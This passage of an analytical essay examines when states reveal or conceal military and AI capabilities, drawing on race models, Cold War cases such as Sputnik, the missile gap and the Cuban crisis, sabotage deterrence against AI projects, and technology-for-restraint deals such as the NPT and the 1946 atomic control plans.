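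In the example, one unit of time is the average time a firm would need to complete the first stage if that stage were possible. A firm publishes a success that comes before 0.10, hides one between 0.10 and 0.29, and quits at 0.29. If research is four times cheaper, firms publish successes until 1.35 and quit at 1.54. The period of concealment is just as long but starts much later.

This supports secrecy towards a rival that is growing discouraged, as Germany was about the atomic bomb by 1942. But the firms publish early successes only because Song and Zhao assume a sizeable reward for doing so, such as a patent. A weapons laboratory gets no patent for telling its enemies about a bomb, so without some other reward it has no reason to publish at any stage. For governments, that reward may be prestige, as it was for the Soviet Union with its first satellite. Publishing in this model also reveals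 the method, so the model doesn't cover a leader that announces a success but keeps the method secret.

### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such races. They paired participants online, with each playing a company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency (£2), far more than anyone could earn from the rounds.

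A winner who had made unsafe choices might lose everything. The risk rose with the share of their choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people.

The data did not support the researchers' preregistered predictions. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. In a group the researchers added later, where the maximum risk was 10 per cent, they chose it 64 per cent of the time. People's general appetite for risk, measured by a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices.

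The finding in the title comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Among pairs who had both just played safe, each step a participant was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out participants' first-round choices. Among people who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, being ahead was, if anything, associated with more unsafe play. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

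The rival's behaviour was a much better predictor. In a simpler version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option more than doubled if the other player had done so in the previous round. The researchers warn that this link may not be causal. If it is, what a leader reveals about its precautions could matter as much as what it reveals about its lead. The experiment can't show the effect of disclosing the gap, because every participant could always see both positions.

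### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the launch as their example of a close race becoming public. They argue that the Americans had underestimated Soviet progress and that the launch set off a race to the bottom.

Sputnik sped the Americans up. They tried to launch their own satellite on 6 December 1957, and the rocket exploded on the launch pad in front of the press. The White House had announced the attempt in October, which turned what engineers had meant as a test into a public contest. This looks like the hurry the model predicts. But the failure only destroyed a rocket and embarrassed the United States, so it is weak evidence of how states behave when haste could cause a shared disaster.

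The rest of the case fits the model less well. American intelligence had expected a Soviet satellite by about the end of 1957, and President Eisenhower was calmer about the launch than Congress and the press. Emery-Xu and colleagues stress Eisenhower's new urgency about Vanguard, the programme behind the December failure. But the satellite that succeeded on 31 January 1958 came from a separate Army team, which had possessed a suitable rocket for more than a year. The Americans closed the gap partly by using a rocket they already had, and no model of this kind allows for that.

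In 1958 Washington also created the space agency NASA and a new defence research agency, and began paying for more science education. In the race model, a state can go faster only by being less careful, but the United States responded to Sputnik mainly by spending more, as the Soviet Union had after Hiroshima.

The launch also shows how much the form of a disclosure matters. That August, the Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, but the news drew much less attention than the satellite did. Six weeks after the announcement, a version of the same rocket launched the satellite, which anyone with a suitable radio could hear.

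### The missile gap

After Sputnik, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. President Eisenhower doubted there was a missile gap. U-2 spy planes had found no large deployment, but they had photographed too little of the country to rule one out. Eisenhower would not reveal the secret flights to reassure the public. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

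By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence to cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational missiles, and the United States had several times as many.

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private information. The Americans rushed because they thought they were weak, and might not have done so if the Soviet Union had proved its claims. In the preprint, the Soviet leaders know they are ahead and take their time, whereas in the journal article they are bluffing in the hope that the Americans will give up. The bluff is the better account, but it doesn't fit a model in which neither side can send a false signal.

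Some American behaviour fits a false belief that the United States was behind. The Air Force put its first Atlas missiles on alert in 1959, although they often failed in tests. But Washington had given Atlas top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the American force at more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, but it had about 850. The force levelled off at 1,054 in 1967, and Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, settled on a force of that size when he already knew that the United States was ahead. A false belief about the gap can't explain why the Americans kept building after they had corrected it.

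McNamara explained in a 1967 speech that he had been unsure what the Soviet Union would build next, and that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. If he was right, revealing the present gap would have slowed the Americans less than revealing Soviet production plans would have.

The Americans disclosed the true gap in October 1961. In a speech cleared by the White House, the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. Khrushchev now knew from the speech that the Americans knew he was behind. The following year he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, within range of the United States.

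Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba resembles the laggard's gamble. He was hostile and behind, and he had a cruder weapon that might work if he used it boldly. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to correct the nuclear balance and how much he wanted to protect Cuba, so Gilpatric's speech may not have been the cause. Even so, the case is a serious objection to the idea that a laggard will calm down once it knows it is far behind.

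### What the models leave out

Both race models assume that disclosure changes what states know about capabilities, but not the capabilities themselves. Proof of feasibility can also help the laggard catch up. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the leader reveals a gap of 0.72. If the laggard learns enough to narrow the gap to 0.54, the risk of disaster in an extremely decisive race rises from 20 to 40 per cent.

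The model also treats enmity as fixed, although Bohr's and Stimson's proposals were meant to change it. If the same disclosure lowered enmity from 0.9 to 0.6, the risk would fall to 10 per cent, even with the narrower gap. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust for this reason, and note that secrecy can get in the way. But the model does not predict whether disclosure will make a rival less hostile.

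The public case also assumes that both states' capabilities become known at once. A leader that discloses its own capability may still not know its rival's. Only the laggard would then know the gap, and neither paper analyses that situation. The models also leave out how long a developer can keep a finished system secret, though *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a longer deployment lag makes it more tempting to abandon an agreement on pacing.

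The race model doesn't account for lies, because it assumes a state knows either its rival's exact capability or only the range it might fall in. Khrushchev's boasts gave the Americans a wrong number for Soviet capability, and the Soviet Union was worse off when the Americans found the right one.

Finally, rivals in these modelled races cannot attack each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues deliberately set aside preventive attacks to study accidents. A laggard in their model that learns it is far behind can only accept defeat or cut corners, whereas a real one might bomb the leader's laboratories.

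## When a revealed capability deters and when it provokes

A rival that learns it is far behind may attack, but it may also back down, which is usually what the leader hopes for when it reveals a new weapon. A hidden weapon cannot have that effect. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system for retaliating with nuclear weapons even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Mahnken notes that Moscow kept it secret for some time, so it could not deter an attack during that time.

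### Two conditions for revealing a secret

Most scholars held that a state has little reason to reveal a capability that depends on secrecy. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) argues that a long peacetime rivalry can change that, because the war in which the secret would be useful may never come, while a rival that underrates its opponent can cause trouble every year. Green and Long expect a state to reveal a capability if the state could replace it and the adversary would probably struggle to counter it.

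Revealing a capability loses its owner less when the enemy is less likely to counter it and when the owner has a substitute. Suppose a secret way of jamming enemy missiles is worth 100 units to its owner, who also has a substitute worth 50. If revealing the secret gives the enemy an even chance of finding a countermeasure, the expected loss is 25, and the owner should reveal it if impressing the enemy is worth more than 25. If the owner had no substitute and the enemy were certain to find a countermeasure, the loss would be 100.

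Green and Long give one example of a capability that Washington revealed and one that it kept secret. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about it. The risk was limited because the Americans had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were a powerful, slow-moving bureaucracy that would resist overhauling its procedures. Washington did not reveal CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme for interfering with Soviet military command, because the Soviets could fairly easily have repaired the weaknesses it exploited.

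### Hunting Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main evidence comes from anti-submarine warfare. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. It kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. After a spy ring told Moscow, the Soviets did so, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability.

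By the mid-1980s American officials were talking openly about attacking Soviet submarines. In 1985 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said American submarines would attack Soviet missile submarines "in the first five minutes of the war". The head of the navy, Admiral James Watkins, wrote the following January that it would wage an aggressive campaign against all Soviet submarines. Neither explained how the navy would do this, and it revealed details of its trailing operations only in 2000. Green and Long conclude that their two conditions explain when Washington hid its abilities and when it advertised them.

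That finding is about American decisions and does not show how the speeches affected Moscow. By then Soviet missile submarines had withdrawn to "bastions", waters near home where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) called this strategy a tribute to American anti-submarine warfare. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, gives a second reason for the withdrawal. Early Soviet missiles had such short ranges that submarines had to approach the American coast, and longer-range missiles let them stay near home.

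Moscow probably learned little from the speeches. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that any reasonable analyst could have inferred from official statements since 1970 that the submarines were targets. If American anti-submarine warfare drove the Soviet navy into its bastions, the navy more likely learned of the threat from the spies and its own experience at sea than from Lehman's remark.

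The speeches also carried a risk. The political scientist Barry Posen, whom Filipoff interviewed for the *1980s Maritime Strategy Series*, was an early critic of the navy's plans and worried that they could lead to nuclear war. A country that starts losing its missile submarines in a conventional war may fear for its whole nuclear deterrent, and a threat to sink them early gives it a reason to plan on launching their missiles early.

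### When the rival copies instead

Both of Green and Long's conditions concern countermeasures. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), a published exchange with Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog took up a different danger, the spread of the technology itself. This danger complicates the theory because a capability that its owner could easily replace may also be easy for others to build. The first condition can therefore favour revealing the capabilities that are easiest to copy.

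The theory contains a partial answer. A clandestine capability works by exploiting a particular weakness in the enemy's equipment or habits, so a copy helps the enemy only against an opponent with a similar weakness. This is a good defence of releasing the airliner intercepts but a poor one of demonstrating an atomic bomb or a powerful AI system, because either would be worth about as much to the rival as to the leader.

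Secrecy guards against copying, but Holmes points out that it can also keep forces from practising with a weapon under realistic conditions, so they may use it badly when they need it.

### Bombers, stealth and a rigged missile test

Mahnken wants disclosure to deter rivals, but he also hopes it will provoke them into spending money on the wrong things. Before revealing a capability, he would have a government ask how much the rival cares about it, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how quickly and at what cost the rival could respond, and how soon the government could make its own next move. A slow, expensive countermeasure is a reason to reveal the capability, since the rival will pay for it.

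His cases all involve the Soviet Union's heavy spending on air and missile defence.

| Programme | What the United States showed, and when | What the Soviet Union is said to have done |
|---|---|---|
| B-1, a bomber that flies low to avoid radar | Developed it in public; cancelled it in 1977, revived it in 1981 and put it into service in 1986 | Kept investing in air defence; built a similar-looking bomber, the Tu-160 |
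| F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft | Announced stealth technology in August 1980; unveiled the aircraft in November 1988, five years after it entered service | Raised its air defence budget by 8 per cent a year |
| B-2, a stealth bomber | Published a fact sheet in 1986; displayed the aircraft in November 1988 | No separate response |
| Homing Overlay Experiment, a test of missile interceptors | Reported a successful interception in June 1984, after three failures | Took American missile defence seriously and feared the cost of competing |

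In War on the Rocks, Mahnken counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 among the successes of this approach, but the dates make that hard to show. He says the Soviet budget began rising after the F-117 entered service, but that was in 1983, when the aircraft was still secret. Washington put the two aircraft on display only three years before the Soviet Union collapsed. The Soviets had known about American stealth research since 1975 from the American press, and their spending could have been a response to the 1980 announcement, to leaks, or to American bombers in general.

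Probably nobody planned the effect, either. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, announced stealth during the 1980 election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of the B-1's cancellation. The Reagan administration, which had accused its predecessor of playing politics, unveiled the F-117 two days after the 1988 election.

The B-1 case has a different weakness. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, claimed in 1987 that American bombers had forced the Soviets to invest more than $120 billion in air defence. But the Soviet Union had spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons between 1945 and the early 1960s, and air defence later took up about 15 per cent of its military budget. American planners chose the B-1 partly because they expected this spending to continue, so the fact that it did is weak evidence that the B-1 increased it.

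According to Mahnken, the test directors of the Homing Overlay Experiment planned to blow up the target if an interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The early interceptors missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth test, the directors removed the explosive but illuminated the target to help the interceptor's sensors find it. Congressional investigators reported in GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) that the deception plan covered only the first two tests and affected neither result. They found no evidence that the Pentagon had deceived Congress about the fourth.

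Soviet leaders worried about American missile defences. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that they "treated Reagan's statement as a real threat". Dobrynin was describing their reaction to Reagan's speech, however, and Mahnken's account does not separate the effect of the test from that of the speech.

Washington caused the clearest example of wasted Soviet spending by accident. Mahnken says the Soviets launched two very expensive programmes, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, in response to American aircraft designed to fly very high and fast. Most of those aircraft never entered service, and the Soviet weapons were poorly suited to stopping the low-flying bombers the United States actually used.

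Mahnken does not judge whether his sources are accurate, and he calls for detailed historical studies. His cases show that Soviet planners paid attention to American weapons and sometimes spent heavily to counter them. The cases don't show that the decision to reveal a weapon, as distinct from the weapon itself, changed what Moscow did. He also doubts that the method would transfer easily to China, whose economy can bear a costly competition far better than the Soviet one could.

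### Revealing a capability during a crisis

Mahnken thinks revelations work better in peacetime, because a new weapon is unlikely to override the political motives behind a crisis. In December 2024 Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, used a mathematical model of crisis bargaining to ask when it might still make sense. They found three situations:

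- A much stronger state can reveal a capability as a substitute for moving ships or troops. This works only if the weaker side notices and understands what it has seen.
- A state facing an equally strong but reckless rival can reveal a capability to make the rival reconsider its gamble. This requires good intelligence about the rival's leaders.
- A state that looks weak because its weapons have performed badly in some other war can reveal a new one to compensate. The study expects this of Russia after its losses in Ukraine.

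The published study explains the model's conclusions in words and illustrates them mainly with imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, so it is more useful as a list of conditions than as evidence that revelations work. Jensen and colleagues also warn that a badly judged revelation could escalate the crisis or give the rival time to prepare a countermeasure.

All three situations involve a rival that misjudges the present balance of power and will calm down once it has the facts. But a rival can judge the present balance correctly and still fear that it will worsen. The study also lists this fear as a cause of war, giving the example of a China that attacks Taiwan because it expects taking the island to get harder.

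### When waiting means losing

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* calls this a commitment problem. Suppose two equally strong states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it. Peace is worth 50 to the rival, and war is worth 40, which is a half chance of winning 100 minus the 10 lost in fighting. Suppose the leader is about to gain a technology that would let it take everything. It could promise to still give the rival 45, which would leave both better off than fighting. But once the leader has the technology, nothing will force it to keep that promise. The rival therefore has to compare a war worth 40 today with a peace worth nothing later.

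A disclosure changes how likely the rival thinks this shift is. With these numbers, the rival will attack if it puts the chance above one in five. If war would cost each side 30, it will attack only if it puts the chance above three in five, and if war would cost 50 or more, it will never attack. A sincere and accurate disclosure can therefore be more dangerous than a bluff the rival only half believes.

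Governments have sometimes attacked to stop a rival from gaining a powerful weapon, and sometimes held back. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither. In all three cases, though, the stronger side feared that a weaker one would catch up. A weaker side that expects to fall behind permanently has more at stake, but it usually has fewer means to attack.

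### The Gilpatric speech and the missiles in Cuba

Roswell Gilpatric's speech of October 1961 is the best-known case of a leading power telling a rival how far behind it was. He gave it to business leaders in Virginia during a crisis over Berlin. It revealed no new weapon. Mahnken describes it as Kennedy calling Khrushchev's bluff. Gilpatric disclosed the American conclusion but protected its source by not mentioning the secret satellites that had photographed the Soviet launch sites.

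There is little sign that the speech deterred Khrushchev. He had already announced on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, that he was dropping his end-of-year deadline for settling Berlin's status. Within days, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, denounced the speech as a threat.

About seven months later, in the spring of 1962, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argue in *We All Lost the Cold War* that American boasts of superiority helped provoke him. The weapons he chose support their view, since a force meant only to stop an invasion of Cuba would not have needed missiles able to reach cities deep inside the United States. In his memoirs, Khrushchev wrote that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power.

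The same memoirs put more weight on protecting Cuba. The United States had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was still trying to bring down Fidel Castro's government. Khrushchev also resented the American missiles stationed in Turkey. None of these reasons depended on Gilpatric's speech, and Khrushchev would have been just as far behind without it.

The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. While Washington believed Khrushchev's boasts, they gave Cuba some protection with little effort on his part. Once Washington had publicly stopped believing them, he needed real missiles within range, and Cuba was the quickest place to put them. On this reading, the speech pushed him towards a dangerous shortcut by making his bluff useless. That is plausible, but no document tying the decision to the speech has settled the argument.

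Khrushchev did not launch a preventive attack. He could expect to build enough long-range missiles within a few years, so he was trying to get through a period of weakness. If a technology had made that weakness permanent, he could not have waited it out.

### Sabotage as a deterrent to an AI breakthrough

Some analysts expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, to be a decisive technology. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of an AI data company, distinguish two kinds of advantage it might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most ways, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If it had a "strategic monopoly", they could not retaliate even with those.

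*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no major power would let a rival approach a strategic monopoly. Each would sabotage the rival's project, or threaten to, and because every power could do this, none would dare to seek a monopoly. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It says that it is describing the incentives states will face, not advocating attacks.

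*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a country can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its nuclear-armed rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, can't tell how close it is, or think they might win. Deliberate disclosure removes the first two conditions, and whether the third still holds depends on how large a lead it reveals.

This reverses the advice of the race models, in which revealing a narrow gap is usually dangerous because both sides drop their precautions. Here the laggard has reason to keep competing if the gap is narrow, but to attack if it is wide. A leader may therefore have to choose between making the race more careless and making itself a more tempting target for attack.

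Espionage makes the choice harder. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if spies can get into an American project, rivals will keep pace by stealing from it, and if they can't, rivals are more likely to attack it. Heavy security may also concentrate the project in a few places, which makes a single attack more effective. The paper suggests that a rival might risk a limited attack, believing the war would stay limited. In the worked example above, that belief would lower the rival's expected losses from war, so it would attack at a lower level of fear.

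### Would a rival see the breakthrough in time?

A threat of sabotage deters only if the rival making it can tell when to carry it out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what such deterrence requires: red lines that states have communicated clearly and can monitor, the ability to act, and the will to follow through. It leaves open how visible a dangerous project would be and how much time would pass between crossing a red line and reaching the goal (the "breakout time").

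Satellites can photograph a large data centre but not what runs inside it, and an advance from a better training method could leave the building looking the same. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI power is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of it are often unreliable. Two governments could assess the same system and disagree about who was ahead.

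The leader could tell its rivals about its progress, but the threat of sabotage gives it a strong reason not to. If it expects an announcement to bring an attack, it will wait until the system is finished and it is too late to attack. Rivals who understand this can't treat silence as reassuring, and may act on rumours. Sabotage deterrence would therefore be stable only if leaders disclosed more than the threat of sabotage encourages them to.

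Developers will also protect themselves. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could only threaten missile strikes, which they think would be dangerously unstable. A rival could no longer start with a small, deniable act, and a missile fired at a data centre on a nuclear power's territory might start a war.

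Other critics doubt that a lead would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, whose work explains why a declining state might attack, does not expect even superintelligence to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If he is right, a state that fell behind would keep its nuclear deterrent and have much less reason to attack. Others think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

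In a paper on international security, OpenAI describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. A century of advances in a decade might expose submarines that navies had expected to stay hidden, though submarine designers could use AI too. But a rival could feel threatened without being sure that its submarines are vulnerable. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

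## Sharing part of the technology in return for restraint

A leader that fears being overtaken or attacked can also offer its rival some of its discoveries if the rival gives up the most dangerous line of work. Stimson's proposal of September 1945 had a small element of this, since he would have offered Moscow a share in the commercial benefits of atomic energy.

Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to ask when such a deal can hold with nobody to enforce it. Their preliminary working paper, *The IAEA Solution*, is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

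### A deal that enforces itself

In the model, two states each choose in every period whether to pay 1 to do AI research or sit out. Research may lead to a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Every discovery is useful immediately, and more valuable to a state whose rival lacks it. Any discovery at the frontier may also produce "transformative AI", which ends the race. From then on, the winner gains something every period and the loser pays a cost. Nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

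Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts research, both return to racing permanently. If the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and only its research can cause accidents. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without doing the research itself.

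Money often can't secure restraint the way shared discoveries can. Suppose the laggard would drop out of the race once it was four discoveries behind, and is now two behind. The leader could pay it to stay out, but the gap would grow with every discovery the leader made. At four, the leader would stop paying, because the laggard would no longer race anyway. A laggard three behind would expect this and start racing while it still had a chance. The leader therefore has no reason to pay at three either, which gives the laggard a reason to race now, at two. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and race. If the leader shares discoveries instead, the laggard stays two behind, and its threat to resume racing doesn't weaken.

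Stafford and Trager also find cases where only money works. Sharing does better than money when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably a long way off. A leader that expects one of its next few discoveries to be decisive does not meet the second condition.

### Why the gap must be neither too large nor too small

If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered any of the technology. If they are worth a lot, no deal is possible. If their value is in between and the final prize is large enough, a deal works only when the laggard is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

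In one example, each discovery is worth 0.9 a period, the winner of the race gains 1 a period and the other side loses 4. The deal holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to sit out the race. If it is three or more, the leader stops sharing.

Sharing one discovery lowers the leader's payoff by about 8.6 over time, because the leader no longer has that discovery to itself. If it refuses, the laggard starts research, and even a laggard with no hope of winning lowers the leader's payoff by about 6.4 through its accidents and its own discoveries. The leader loses less by refusing in that case, so it shares only if it runs a real risk of losing the race. Higher stakes can therefore make the leader more willing to share. If the loser of the race loses 1 a period instead of 4, the leader has less to fear and won't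 share, whatever the size of its lead.

A deal can survive even if one side could cheat without being seen. In one version of Stafford and Trager's model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, but the laggard may still keep to the deal because research costs money and an accident would expose it. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. That deal can fail through bad luck, because a leader that has found nothing new looks the same as one that is hiding a discovery. Each version hides information from only one side, whereas real rivals may each be unable to see some of what the other is doing.

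The larger difficulty is that the laggard must accept that its rival will get the decisive technology. In the model, it can do nothing afterwards except bear the consequences. A state that expected to lose its sovereignty would want much more in return than a stream of older discoveries. It might also attack, a possibility that Stafford and Trager leave to later work.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

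The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, is a real-world example of sharing technology in return for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

By the end of 1966 Washington and Moscow had agreed on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons technology, but they had not planned to offer peaceful nuclear technology in return. Other countries objected to a treaty that split the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. According to a 1958 American intelligence estimate, several of the objectors could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers added the promises on peaceful technology from the second half of 1967. Stafford and Trager see this as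 an example of the Goldilocks effect, because the objectors were close enough to a bomb for the superpowers to want to offer them technology, and most were far enough from one to accept.

Dane Swango, whose objection they report, denies that the treaty was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping countries that renounced the bomb, and that it shared nuclear technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. The trade looks clearer after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, when most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements.

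President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow enormously within a decade, but today there are only nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, since many of its members also had a superpower's promise of protection. It is also weak evidence about deals between rivals, because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the first draft together and offered it to weaker countries, and neither gave up its own weapons. China and France, which already had the bomb, did not join until 1992.

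### Does the payment help build the bomb?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that suppliers thought harmless, such as training scientists.

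India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use. The United States gave Iran a research reactor while the two were allies. Fuhrmann describes in *Iran’s Nuclear Program* how Iran secretly used fuel pellets from that reactor in plutonium experiments between 1988 and 1992.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reaches a more reassuring conclusion about nuclear power. He lists 28 countries that built, inherited or began building power reactors and did not pursue a bomb between 1945 and 2009. Of the 17 countries that did pursue one after 1954, only five had started a power programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running.

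Miller gives two reasons why a nuclear power programme can discourage a weapons project. A power programme attracts inspectors and foreign spies, so a weapons project alongside it is easier to detect. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to get a bomb. Iraq then acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed. A power programme also gives a country something to lose, since most reactors depend on imported fuel and only 12 countries made the fuel rods for the most common type.

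The two findings are compatible, because Fuhrmann counts agreements of every kind while Miller counts only power stations. Miller's definition leaves out research reactors such as the Canadian one in India. Part of the link Fuhrmann found may also exist because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help. According to Stafford and Trager, his study also found that joining the NPT made a country less likely to start a weapons programme, so help that comes with a pledge is safer than help alone.

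The most useful distinction for a leader deciding what to offer in return for restraint is between supplies and knowledge, because a supplier can stop delivering fuel but cannot take back what it has taught a country's scientists. Fuhrmann recommends making customers promise not to build plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, the steps closest to a bomb.

In May 2026 a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without agreement, the third such failure in a row, according to *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (Lederer, 2026). The United States insisted on faulting Iran, and Iran refused. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that Iran also objected because the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under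 IAEA safeguards. A country deciding whether to accept inspections in exchange for technology will notice that inspections did not protect those sites.

### Who goes first: the plans of 1946

The United States had sought a bargain with its main rival more than 20 years before the NPT. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to prepare for the UN talks on atomic energy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including Oppenheimer, proposed an international agency that would run the dangerous activities itself, from uranium mining onwards, and leave the rest to individual countries.

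The plan required the United States to reveal what it knew, and Oppenheimer (1946), in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, acknowledged that passing on any of this knowledge could speed up a rival's effort. The committee's answer was to disclose it in stages. In his covering letter, Acheson (1946), in *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, listed four:

1. While governments debated the plan, they would get enough information to judge whether it could work.
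2. When the agency came into being, it would get most of the remaining science.
3. When it was ready to run production plants, it would get the industrial know-how.
4. When it took over research on explosives, it would learn how to build a bomb.

The committee estimated that the first stage of disclosure might save as much as a year for a country able to build a bomb in five years, though it doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work that fast. The Soviet Union probably stood to gain less than that, because its spies had already delivered a bomb design, which the committee did not intend to disclose until stage four.

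Acheson's committee set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, and Baruch made it harsher. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He wanted punishment for violators to be guaranteed, and no great power to be able to protect them with its veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with the bomb banned first and controls set up afterwards.

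| Proposal | First step | Later steps | Who had to trust the other side first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | The United States reveals some science | The agency takes over mines, then plants, then explosives research; American bomb-making ends at an unstated date | Each a little, but the Soviet Union for longer |
| Baruch, June 1946 | An international authority controls and inspects atomic work everywhere, and can punish violators | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and hands over its know-how | The Soviet Union |
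| Gromyko, June 1946 | Every country bans the bomb, and existing bombs are destroyed within three months | Governments work out how to check compliance | The United States |

A later forum post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, calls the American side of Baruch's offer "a pinky promise". Gromyko's offer was no better, since it would have required the Americans to destroy the world's only atomic bombs with no way to check whether Moscow was building its own.

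At the end of December the UN commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the talks dragged on until the Soviet test of 1949.

Stafford and Trager's model helps explain why neither order worked. In their deal, the laggard keeps its ability to race, but under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would have lost control of its mines and plants while the Americans still had bombs. Moscow would then have had no way to punish a broken promise. The two sides also disagreed about how far behind the Soviet Union was. Groves predicted that a Soviet bomb was many years away, which made concessions seem unnecessary. Soviet scientists were promising Moscow an early bomb, so it seemed foolish to stay out of the race.

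Better sequencing might still have failed, since Stalin was probably set on having his own bomb. But Acheson's stages were the most promising part of the plans, because each would have shown whether the other side was keeping its word before the next one required a larger concession.

### Locks and shields

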